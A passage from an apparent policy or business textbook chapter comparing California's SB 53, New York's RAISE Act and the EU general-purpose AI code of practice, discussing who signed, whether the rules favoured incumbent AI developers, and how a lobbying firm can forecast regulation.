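| Safety framework | Published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, among others | Firms must follow it, review it yearly and justify major changes within 30 days |
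| Report on each new model | Several developers published "system cards" with test results | Summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role; a system card can serve as the report |
| Incident reports | No dedicated state channel | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Left to each developer | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
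| Whistleblowers | General protection for reporting illegal conduct | Protection for safety staff who report catastrophic risks; an anonymous internal channel |

The first two duties cost little for firms that already had frameworks. The law sets no minimum level of safety for either duty, so a developer with a weak framework complies if it publishes and follows it. The other three duties went further than common practice.

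Anthropic now keeps its compliance framework for SB 53 and similar laws separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. The company argues that the law stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grows. That is true of the commitments in the compliance framework, but Anthropic can still change the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law.

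New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature first passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and made most duties similar to California's.

### Who signed the EU code and who refused

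The EU's AI Act already included duties for general-purpose models, so developers could no longer prevent a law, but they could still influence the details. Independent experts drafted a code of practice in consultation with companies and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties applied. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, makers of the most advanced models are expected to write a safety framework and a report on each model, which most leading developers were already doing.

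The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

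Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had published its own safety framework that February, so it wasn't rejecting such frameworks in general. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright requirements overreach. Google signed but warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek hadn't signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

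Companies that reject the code must still obey the Act and show by other means that they comply. They mainly lose a simpler way to show compliance, which is most useful to a company whose existing practice already matches the code.

### Workable rules or rules that suit incumbents

On a favourable reading, the early frameworks, like DuPont's offer, showed lawmakers what was feasible. SB 1047 tried to set prescriptive rules for models before there was agreement on what the rules should be, and it did not become law. SB 53 required what several companies were already doing, and added incident reports and whistleblower protection. It also removed a reason to cut corners, since a developer that keeps publishing its risk assessments no longer has to worry that a large rival will stop publishing its own.

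A more sceptical reading is that incumbents got the law set at a level they already met. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described the code as "aligned with" the needs of AI stakeholders, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. A weak law can also help a company's reputation. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, firms sometimes lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from behaving responsibly under them.

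California legislators amended SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took risk assessments of internally used models out of the public reports. All three changes helped the large developers. Developers generally weren't doing such audits, so the removal of that requirement fits the sceptical reading. Illinois has since required yearly audits from 2028, which suggests that California dropped them for political reasons and not because they were unworkable.

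Other evidence counts against the idea that SB 53 raised rivals' costs. Legislators lifted the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted smaller competitors. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, an Anthropic representative praised the distinction between large and small companies and said the company didn't want even to be accused of stifling competition. Several technology trade groups opposed the bill or wanted further amendments, so incumbents were not united behind it. The evidence therefore supports the sceptical reading more strongly on the level at which the rule was set than on harm to competitors.

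Anthropic also asked for additions to the bill, including more detail about developers' tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. A company trying to weaken the standard wouldn't ask for these, although the request carried little risk once the text was nearly settled.

Better evidence would show who requested each change and when. California's lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not the amendments it sought. Public letters are more useful. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that SB 1047 should not create a new state agency or let the state penalise developers before any harm occurred. The August draft dropped the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. A researcher could compare such letters with successive drafts to see whether legislators mostly removed duties that the letter-writers didn't already meet.

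Cost data would also help show whether SB 53 raised rivals' costs. If it did, companies that had no framework in 2025 should have spent much more on compliance than companies that had one, and some should have lost customers or stayed below the law's thresholds. Large vendors' market share grew after GDPR, which shows that a new law can have this effect. If early practice mainly showed what was workable, later laws should add duties as developers learn to meet them. Illinois's audits are an early sign of that.

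### Forecasting a rule while lobbying on it

Early compliance gives a company a stake in the rule. The aluminium producer Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level by 2003, and one of its executives backed mandatory limits, provided that the law gave credit for past cuts. A company in that position wants the rule it forecast to be adopted, because its spending pays off only if that happens, whereas a company that has paid for a campaign against a rule wants the rule to fail.

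The Munich company could face this problem on a small scale. If it joins the national committee that comments on the bias standard and proposes its own test method, its staff will probably overestimate the chance that the final standard matches what they already do. They might then buy an outside certificate too early.

A firm that lobbies on a rule should have someone else forecast it, such as the finance team or an outside adviser who doesn't sell compliance work. The lobbyists can supply facts, for example which committee members have changed their minds, but they shouldn't estimate the probability. Before the campaign starts, the forecaster should write down two probabilities, one assuming the firm campaigns and one assuming it doesn't. The difference between them is the effect the firm expects the campaign to have. The compliance budget should use the probability that matches what the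 firm actually does.

The firm should also avoid basing that budget on the cost estimates it gives to legislators. Industry's highest warnings about the cost of the acid rain programme were several times the estimate that utilities used for their own planning.
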